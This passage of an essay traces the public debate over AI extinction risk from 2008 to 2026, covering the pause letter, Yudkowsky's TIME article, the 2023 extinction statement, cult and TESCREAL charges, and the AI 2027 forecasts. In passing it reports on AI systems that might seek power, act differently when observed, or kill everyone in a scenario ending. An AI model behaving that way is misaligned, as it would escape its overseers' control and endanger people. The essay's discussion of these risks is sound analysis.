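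Steven Pinker had been dismissive for longer. In 2008 he said there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity", and listed the domed cities and jet-pack commuters that futurists had promised in his childhood (quoted in The Daily Omnivore's *Rapture of the Nerds*, 2012). His 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* gave a fuller argument, which he has extended in essays since. He wrote that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. Humans have both because natural selection produced both, he argued, but engineers have no reason to build a desire to dominate into a machine. He also found the disaster stories self-contradictory, because they require people brilliant enough to create a superintelligence but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine clever enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand what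 its owners meant.

The usual answer to Pinker's first point is Bostrom's, that almost any goal can lead a machine to seek power, so nobody needs to build in a desire for it. As Russell put it, a robot told to fetch the coffee can't fetch it if it's dead. To the second point, advocates reply that a clever machine might know what its makers intended and still pursue whatever goal their training had given it. Pinker's question about testing is harder to dismiss, because the answer depends on how careful companies would be, and in 2018 neither side had much evidence about that.

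He also argued that predictions of doom have downsides, whatever the odds that they are right. People have limited resources and a limited capacity for worry, he said, and those who hear often enough that the end is near may give up on problems they could solve.

### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky did not share the field's new comfort. Alexander reported that by early 2022 Yudkowsky was telling colleagues that the problem was harder than they thought and that their clever solutions would fail. On 1 April that year, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI was adopting a "Death With Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or put up much of a fight. Since survival was out of reach, he argued, people should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

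He defined dignity as the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. On this scale, doubling a very small chance adds about one bit, whether it goes from one in a thousand to two in a thousand or from one in a million to two in a million. Someone who expects to die can therefore still do work that counts, and can measure it without pretending that success is likely.

Part of his purpose was to discourage desperate behaviour. He argued that people who cannot bear bad odds tend to assume some convenient fact that would make their plan work, and that after a few such assumptions their plans no longer fit the real world. He also insisted that the emergency did not justify extreme or unethical acts, because in real life they would not save anyone.

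The date left readers unsure whether the post was serious. At the end, an imaginary questioner asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky first answers that of course it is, then says it is a preview of what he might need to say later, and finally leaves readers to choose which mental world to live in. Most readers concluded that he meant it. Some were grateful that he had spoken plainly, and others found the post crushing.

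The best-known replies came from people who also took the danger seriously. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, answered within days with a post titled *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games, an "out" is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one, and a good player who is behind plays as though it will come. Ladish thought this was close to what Yudkowsky was recommending, but that people would take "dignity" as an instruction to give up. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected to using dignity points as motivation at all. Within two years, MIRI itself had turned to public campaigning rather than giving up.

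## 2023: extinction warnings reach the public and "cult" becomes a political charge

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. About two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, the charity that had organised the mild open letter of 2015, published a much blunter one, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not.

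The letter never mentioned extinction. The closest it came was asking whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", alongside questions about propaganda and lost jobs. Most of its proposals were ordinary regulation, such as outside audits, watermarks to identify AI-made material, and legal liability for harm. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio were among the first thousand or so to sign, and the number of signatures later passed 31,000.

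Someone shared the letter on social media too early, and pranksters added false names, including that of Yann LeCun, who rejected its premise. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) admitted the problem and said staff had since improved their checks. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, who said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute answered that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for a system's power. No leading company paused, and Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter.

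Mitchell had a particular reason to object, because the letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models that she had written with Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They thought the letter encouraged people to imagine a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" while companies took artists' work, exploited the workers who filter AI outputs and concentrated power in a few hands. They also noted that a footnote listed eugenics among technologies with only "potentially" catastrophic effects.

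The letter discussed propaganda, liability and the power of "unelected tech leaders", so its critics exaggerated when they claimed that it addressed none of the present harms. But it left out exploited workers and stolen data, the harms they had spent years documenting.

### The airstrike line

Yudkowsky refused to sign for the opposite reason. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He said that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Engineers usually learn from their failures, he argued, but nobody would survive the first failure with a superintelligence to learn from it. He expected a solution to take decades, so he thought a six-month pause would not help much.

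He therefore proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold and lower the permitted amount of computation over time. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should also accept some risk of nuclear war if preventing large training runs required it.

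The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) shows how this sounded to people hearing it for the first time. On 30 March a reporter read out the prediction that everyone would die and asked whether she agreed that it did not sound good. The room laughed, and he said it sounded crazy and asked whether it was. Jean-Pierre said several times that the government had a comprehensive process, called his question "pretty dramatic" and thanked him for the drama. The next reporter called his own question, about an American journalist under arrest in Russia, "a little more serious".

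Readers quickly accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and some said he wanted nuclear strikes. He answered both charges within two days. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, and that an honest advocate of a treaty should say what enforcing it might involve. He distinguished this from unlawful violence, which he did not endorse. He also denied proposing the use of nuclear weapons. He meant that the allies should bomb a dangerous data centre by conventional means *even if* its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and the article's wording supports him. He gave Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent, but conceded that striking a country for breaking a treaty it had never signed would be extraordinary.

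People who shared his concern about AI were divided over the article. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one member described sending it to four friends outside the movement. One friend could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought caution made sense if experts believed it might. Another found the danger easy to understand but the article overwrought. Other members expected the article to hurt their credibility with people who were sympathetic to safety work but wanted to use AI. One predicted a "boy who cried wolf" problem, in which a few years without a disaster would persuade the public that the alarm had been false.

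One critic in that discussion accepted that the plan made sense for Yudkowsky, who thought disaster almost certain, but called it "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the odds below 20%. The odds matter less than this critic suggested. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of extinction is 20%, that a treaty would halve it, and that enforcing the treaty would add a 5% chance of a nuclear war that killed half of humanity. The treaty would lower expected deaths by 10% of the world's population and raise them by 2.5%, so even someone who put the odds at 20% should favour it. The weak point is that nobody could show that a treaty would halve the danger, or that nuclear powers would back down when threatened.

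The article still did lasting damage to the movement's reputation, because critics who called it a cult could now quote its best-known writer recommending airstrikes. Before that, they had to rely on odd beliefs and a deleted forum post as evidence.

### Twenty-two words

In early May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May he and Bengio headed the list of signatories to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

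David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested using one sentence because a longer letter gives people more to disagree with. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Fortune that "people might object to small details" (*Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023). He also left out remedies, telling Roose that the centre had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that would dilute the message. The sentence did not specify how AI might kill everyone, so a researcher who feared AI escaping human control could sign alongside one who feared terrorists using it to design a virus.

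The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was meant mainly to show people who was already worried. It explained in a preamble that experts could find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many shared that concern. Common knowledge requires each person to know something and to know that the others know it too. A professor who privately fears extinction may keep quiet if she thinks her colleagues would laugh, and they may keep quiet for the same reason. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming out". According to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, he said it was a common misconception, even among AI researchers, that there were only "a handful of doomers".

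In The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, he later described how he had gathered the names. He said some people would sign before any of their friends had, others needed two or three friends on the list, and others needed seven. He approached them in that order over about a month. He thought emailing everybody at once would have failed completely.

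This was shrewd organising, and it affects how much the signatures prove. A person who signs only after seven friends have signed is not giving an independent opinion. But Hendrycks was helping people admit to a belief that many of them may have formed on their own. The list is good evidence that concern about extinction was common among leading researchers, though weaker evidence that each of them had examined the arguments separately.

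The statement did much to answer the complaint that only an internet sect believed in the danger. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed signatories who had written the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, along with professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the security expert Bruce Schneier also signed, as did Ray Kurzweil, whose hopes for the Singularity had prompted much of the earlier mockery. A forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope that the statement would shift the "overton window", the range of opinions people can express without seeming extreme. Officials changed their tone. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". When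 reporters asked Jean-Pierre about the statement, two months after the laughter, she called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said that its risks had to come first.

The statement was brief and gave no reasons. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. Readers new to the arguments got a prediction of possible doom on the authority of eminent people, with no reasoning to check, which is roughly what a sceptic expects from a prophet. Signing also did not oblige anyone to do anything. Fortune suspected that this had helped to attract Altman and Amodei, since the statement advertised the power of their products and left them free to go on building. One signatory later wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* that the 2023 statement had "very obviously"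 not been a pause or a call for any particular law. The company heads' names made the warning much harder to dismiss as the worry of a fringe group, but also much more open to the charge of being marketing, which returned in force in September 2026.

### Baptists, bootleggers and cultists

A week later Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested heavily in AI, published an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World". He predicted that AI would give every child a tireless tutor and every scientist a brilliant assistant, and then asked why so many people were panicking.

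Andreessen answered with a theory borrowed from the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1983 Yandle observed that two groups in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists backed them on moral grounds, which made the laws respectable, and bootleggers backed them because they profited from selling illegal drink while the shops were shut. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI threatened humanity, and the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted regulation to protect them from start-ups and free, open-source rivals. He thought the bootleggers usually won, citing banking reform after 2008, which he said had left the largest banks even larger.

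This is his best argument, because it does not depend on whether the believers are right or sincere. Some evidence also supported it. Altman had told a Senate committee in May that the government should license the most powerful AI systems, and rich companies can get licences more easily. But *Time* reported in June that OpenAI had also lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law, which a company that wanted regulation to protect it from competitors would not obviously do.

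Andreessen then wrote that California was famous for its cults, and named the Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family. He said that "AI risk" had become another, and that it had attracted some real experts and several rich donors, among them the disgraced cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried. He quoted Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, inserting AI in square brackets. The "dramatic events" that believers thought necessary became AI bans, airstrikes on data centres and nuclear strikes on unregulated AI.

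Andreessen claimed that the group showed the full range of cult behaviour but did not describe any of it. He mentioned no leader whom members were forbidden to criticise, no control over their money and no punishment of doubters. He pointed to a similarity between two sets of beliefs, and the word "cult" and the list of notorious murders made this sound like evidence about conduct. His reference to nuclear strikes repeated a misreading that Yudkowsky had publicly corrected more than two months earlier.

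Andreessen wrote that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. Yudkowsky's article had already said that the danger did not depend on consciousness. A chess program beats people without being alive. Andreessen had a stronger point when he asked what observation would prove the believers wrong. Advocates can name partial tests, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects that someone is watching, and laboratories have since run many of them. But no experiment can safely test whether AI would kill everyone.

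Yann LeCun was a more awkward opponent. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and the leaders of Meta, where he then worked, had not signed the statement. He answered the pause letter with a joke about the Catholic Church demanding a six-month moratorium on the printing press in 1440, in case ordinary people read the Bible for themselves. Later that year he wrote that "AI doomism" was becoming indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion, with prophecies about an all-powerful entity that does not exist. The two comparisons differ, since the first casts the people worried about AI as a powerful church guarding its authority and the second as a fringe sect waiting for the end.

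LeCun's main argument was technical. He agreed with Pinker that an intelligent machine would not necessarily want to dominate anyone, thought that language models understood little about the physical world and could not plan, and expected engineers to make advanced AI safe gradually, as they had done with jet engines. He and Yudkowsky disagreed most deeply on this last point. Engineers improved jet engines by studying the ones that failed. That method should work for advanced AI if its early failures are small and survivable, but it cannot work if the first serious failure kills everyone. Neither comparison with religion helps settle this disagreement.

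In October LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would shut out open research, and said that Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition. Andreessen had made the same argument, but LeCun personally knew the people he named. LeCun's employer, Meta, gave away its own models, so it had money at stake too.

### TESCREAL

Critics on the left had been developing a religious comparison of their own. Gebru, who had lost her job at Google in a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once been a longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023. They set out the theory behind it in *First Monday*, an academic journal, in April 2024. The letters stand for:

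- transhumanism, the aim of improving human beings by technology
- extropianism, an optimistic and mostly libertarian version of it from the 1990s
- singularitarianism, the expectation of Vinge's and Kurzweil's Singularity
- cosmism, in a modern form that looks forward to spreading through space and merging with machines
- rationalism, meaning the community around LessWrong
- effective altruism
- longtermism

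Gebru and Torres argue that these are one "bundle" with overlapping members and common origins in twentieth-century eugenics. In their account, followers expect a paradise of enhanced or digital people if they succeed and extinction if they fail, and stakes that large excuse almost any harm done along the way. They count both people who want to build AI faster and people who fear it as followers. Gebru has called the bundle a "secular religion selling AGI enabled utopia and apocalypse". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost any mental task.

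They can cite a good deal of history in support. Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast for the Singularity, and Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. The theory also explains why people who think AI might kill everyone have so often gone on to found or join AI companies, which puzzles outsiders. If superintelligence is coming anyway and will bring either heaven or extinction, it matters enormously that the right people build it first.

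Ozy Brennan wrote in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, that the acronym TESCREAL treats quite different philosophies as a single movement and that its proponents take thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the term linked him with cosmists, though he had never met one. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for a left-leaning technology institute, called TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that lumps together groups whose principles contradict one another. The philosopher Seth Lazar found it highly polemical, and Torres replied that this depended on the reader.

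The bundle fits some people much better than others. A donor who buys malaria nets because of an argument about effective charity has little to do with digital immortality. Yudkowsky shared the old dream of a technological paradise, but by 2023 he was asking governments to shut down every large computing cluster, which would delay it. Hinton and Bengio hardly fit, since they reached their conclusions about AI risk after careers building neural networks.

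Andreessen and Gebru both used the language of religion to criticise concern about AI risk, but they disagreed about regulation. Andreessen wanted the government to let companies build AI as fast as they could, while Gebru and her co-authors wanted it to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products did. Each also regarded the other as part of the problem. In October 2023 Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that listed "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" beside "existential risk" among the ideas it said were used to demoralise society. Two writers in *Current Affairs* called the manifesto a perfect example of TESCREAL.

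### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

The most common complaint that summer became that warnings of AI doom distract from the harm AI already does, an objection that doesn't depend on comparing those warnings to religion. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. The editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It added that the subject lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion, while people already harmed by biased or intrusive systems go unheard.

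Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues made a simpler argument in *Noema* magazine in July. They wrote that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so if extinction becomes a priority, something else must receive less. But Hendrycks had said when the statement came out that societies can manage several risks at once and should deal with present harms as well. Both claims are plausible, but hardly anyone who made either claim had tested it.

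Late in 2023 someone who worked in AI governance, and was closer to the people worried about extinction, tried to check in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum whether the extinction warnings had drawn attention and money away from AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI in October had covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, called it "quite comprehensive". The Ford Foundation gave her organisation $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Several leading critics of AI companies gained Twitter followers faster once extinction was in the news.

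The study also used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in fourteen other topics, controlling for general interest in AI. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, those for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3, those for copyright fell by 0.3, and those for "AI ethics" fell by about 0.1. These estimates assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search at once, which the study acknowledges is not true.

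The AI safety summit that Britain held in November, however, was one piece of evidence for the sort of crowding out that the critics had in mind. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with subjects connected to extinction, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already handling present harms. That may be so, but ministers have limited time for summits.

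Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published a much better test of the effect on the public in *PNAS* in 2025. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or praised its benefits, and then asked them how worried they were about various dangers.

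Reading the catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but left their concern about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, as high as before. If talk of extinction distracted people from those harms, that concern should have fallen. In every group, people were much more worried about the immediate harms to begin with.

This is strong evidence against the idea that alarming stories make people worry less about other problems. It does not rule out other versions of the objection. Participants in an experiment can say they are very concerned about as many dangers as they like, but a legislature that spends a month on one bill cannot spend that month on another. Reading a few headlines once is also different from seeing years of coverage.

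Lennard revived the objection in September 2026 in a form that survey results can hardly refute. She declined to guess whether the chief executives who had just called for a slowdown meant it, but argued that either way, talk of extinction was a "highly convenient" way to avoid answering for harms that everyone could see. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She traced the habit to the one-sentence statement of 2023, which she found full of theological overtones, with a threshold approaching and either destruction or salvation beyond it.

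Her own examples count against the stronger claim that such talk works as a distraction. After more than three years of public warnings about extinction, campaigns against data centres were larger than ever. She may still be right that executives would rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than their water use, in which case the remedy is to ask them about both.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

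On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who made the decision had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, had worked for Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of a charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations. The other two were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora.

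The board gave no further explanation. Unusually, OpenAI was controlled by a non-profit board that had a duty to humanity and none to investors. Many people in Silicon Valley concluded that believers in an AI apocalypse had used that power to stop a successful business. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote within days that the board members' "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed the benefits of AI to the world. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Sutskever signed their letter and said that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

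The episode damaged effective altruism's reputation more than any essay had. The movement was already in disgrace over Bankman-Fried, one of its largest donors, whom a jury had convicted of fraud two weeks earlier. Now people who had never heard of LessWrong heard effective altruism described as the creed that had nearly destroyed OpenAI. Investors who wanted faster AI progress began to use "EA" as an insult, like "doomer".

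Later evidence does not support the story of a religious coup. Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive for a few days, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information and misled the directors for years. For example, she said, the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also accused him of giving the board inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes, but her complaint there was about his honesty. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI's new board blamed a breakdown of trust, and found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published that finding in March 2024, nearly four months after the word "religion" had appeared in the business press.

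## 2024 to 2026: tired audiences and forecasts that slipped

The warnings lost much of their influence on governments over the next year. In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to plan against catastrophes. In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. That week the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best and had apparently cost far less. Politicians in Washington increasingly described AI as a race with China.

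In February 2025 JD Vance, the American vice-president, told a summit in Paris that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit, but the French hosts called theirs the AI Action Summit. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name in June, though both institutes continued to test models for dangerous abilities.

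Chatbots' mistakes also made doom seem remote. In May 2024 Google's new AI summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. Sam Altman had compared GPT-5 to a "PhD-level expert" in every topic, but soon after its release in August 2025 users found that it kept counting three b's in "blueberry". In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalled that the head of Salesforce had promised a "digital labor revolution" from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Newport reported that outside programming the agents had failed to live up to the hype.

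A blunder shows that a system is unreliable, but it is little evidence of what later systems will be able to do. Even so, most people judge AI by the version they have used. Slow progress would be a fair reason to expect the danger later, but David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", drew a much stronger conclusion after GPT-5, writing that "The Doomer narratives were wrong."

The people he meant disagreed. The journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety for *MIT Technology Review* in late 2025. According to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the version of the article in his newsletter Obsolete, most now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. Jeffrey Ladish, who had urged readers in 2022 to play to their outs, said "Thank God we have more time". But the interviewees were frustrated that politicians had taken one disappointing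 product as a reason to drop the subject. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, pointed out that researchers used to expect human-level AI in many decades and now mostly expected it within twenty years. She thought even thirty years would be urgent.

Other advocates had become more desperate. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) quoted Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, as saying "we've run out of time" to put adequate safeguards in place. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Wong that the world was "two years away from something we could lose control over". These remarks appeared two weeks after GPT-5's release, so casual readers would have heard in the same month that the danger was close and that the latest model made spelling mistakes.

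### Why attention fades

Warning fatigue occurs when people pay less attention to warnings, or believe them less, after hearing many and seeing no disaster follow. An election and a Chinese competitor explain much of the change in government policy after 2023, even without warning fatigue. Issues also fade from view for reasons unrelated to failed forecasts.

The American economist Anthony Downs gave the classic account of how the public loses interest in a problem in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He thought that public attention to most domestic problems goes through five stages. At first only experts and interest groups worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage people learn what a solution would cost, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit millions of them. In the fourth,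 interest declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject because it feels threatening, and others get bored. In the last stage the issue gets occasional bursts of attention, but the agencies and laws created at the peak usually survive.

AI risk followed this pattern fairly closely. Within months of the alarm of spring 2023, Britain held a summit and founded an institute, and Biden signed an order. The costs became clearer in the fight over the California bill, when opponents said it would drive away investment and hurt start-ups. The institutes outlived the enthusiasm, as Downs would have expected. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), by the political scientists B. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood, checked his theory against the dates when American agencies were created and reorganised. It found that this activity peaks during public concern or just after it, so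 advocates who want a new institution have only a short time to get one.

Downs also said that the problems that go through the cycle hurt only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and have no lasting excitement of their own. Extinction by AI is an extreme case of the first trait, since it has hurt nobody so far, though it would kill everyone. The second trait fits too, because many people use AI or own shares in the companies that make it. The third fits badly because new models keep AI in the news. This gives the subject more chances to come back than poverty or bad bus services had, and public alarm did return in September 2026.

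Downs was writing about conditions that were usually at their worst before the public noticed them, whereas the AI systems people worry about grow more capable whether or not anyone is paying attention. Attention can also fall without belief falling. *Environment an enduring concern*, a review in Resources of a decade of American polls, describes how pollution largely vanished from people's lists of the biggest problems while their support for protecting the environment held up.

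### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the forecast that did most to attach a date to the danger, came out in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before in a public dispute. His reputation as a forecaster came from a scenario he wrote in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which foresaw training runs costing $100 million, American restrictions on exporting AI chips, and models that reason step by step before they answer. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) extended that work, using about 25 war games and comments from more than 100 people.

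AI 2027 follows an invented company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. In mid-2025, AI agents impress in demonstrations but bungle ordinary tasks. OpenBrain then builds enormous data centres and trains a model with about 200 times the computation used for GPT-4. By early 2026, AI is automating much of the company's programming. During 2027, the AIs take over AI research, each generation helps to build a better one, and OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within the year. The scenario has two endings, a "race" in which AI eventually kills everyone and a "slowdown" in which people keep control.

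The disappointing agents that Newport described were therefore part of the forecast. The date in the title caused trouble because 2027 was the authors' modal (single most likely) year, not their median, the date by which they put the chance at 50%. The mode and median differ whenever a forecast has a long tail. In an invented example, a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next four years 10%, and spreads the rest over the decades after that. 2027 is the most likely year by a wide margin, but she still thinks there is an 80% chance that the event will not happen that year, and her median is 2030.

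Scott Alexander had explained this on the day of publication in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and advised readers to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast" scenario. But far more people see a title than read the blog post explaining it, and a team that names its work after a year it thinks will pass uneventfully should expect the public to hold it to that year.

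Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland have at least published their changes of mind. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates they gave over the years for artificial general intelligence, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every mental task.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
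|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When Kokotajlo and Lifland announced the later dates, newspapers ran headlines such as the *Guardian*'s "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The two complained that reporters had compared their old modal year with a new median, which made the delay look bigger than it was, and had implied that they were once confident about 2027. Both complaints are fair, but their forecasts did slip in only nine months, by nearly three years for Kokotajlo and about four for Lifland. Lifland had earlier moved his forecast much further in the other direction, from 2060 to 2031.

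Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, they estimated that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. They had predicted that the best score on a standard programming test would reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than they had forecast, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. They also admitted that a graph they published with the scenario contained an error.

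The blog Second Thoughts was less impressed, pointing out that the 65% came mostly from measures such as test scores and data centres, and that by the authors' own estimate AI was speeding up programmers only 17% as much as predicted. That is a serious objection, because the whole story depends on AI speeding up AI development. One of the authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the forecast, which suggested that customers were finding the systems useful.

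Forecast dates began to move earlier again in 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. They had been wrong to expect China to merge its AI projects by then. They called their forecast of how much the public would be thinking about AI their biggest error, since the survey they used to track it showed no change.

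Other forecasters had mostly erred in the opposite direction. Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with the results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within effective altruism, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he found his own forecasts too slow as well. In August 2025 he had guessed that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September of that year. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI most. The median researcher in a large December 2024 survey had expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054, but by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important ones. Todd rated *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the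 period.

The sharpest revision came in the autumn. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, which would put the real world five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. On 10 November all of them forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They define this as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AIs. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028, and called for an industry-wide pause.

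Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The model had failed badly, and they published preliminary guesses about why. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is himself very worried about AI, thought they were right to move their dates earlier but was wary of the size of the jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warned that a plan that works only if everything happens in 2027 is as bad as one that assumes nothing will.

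Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then earlier again within 19 months. This is partly to his credit, because someone following evidence should sometimes be surprised in each direction, while a prophet who wants to keep his followers predictably postpones the end each time it fails to arrive. But swings of two or three years in a matter of months also show that each date is only a rough estimate.

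### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

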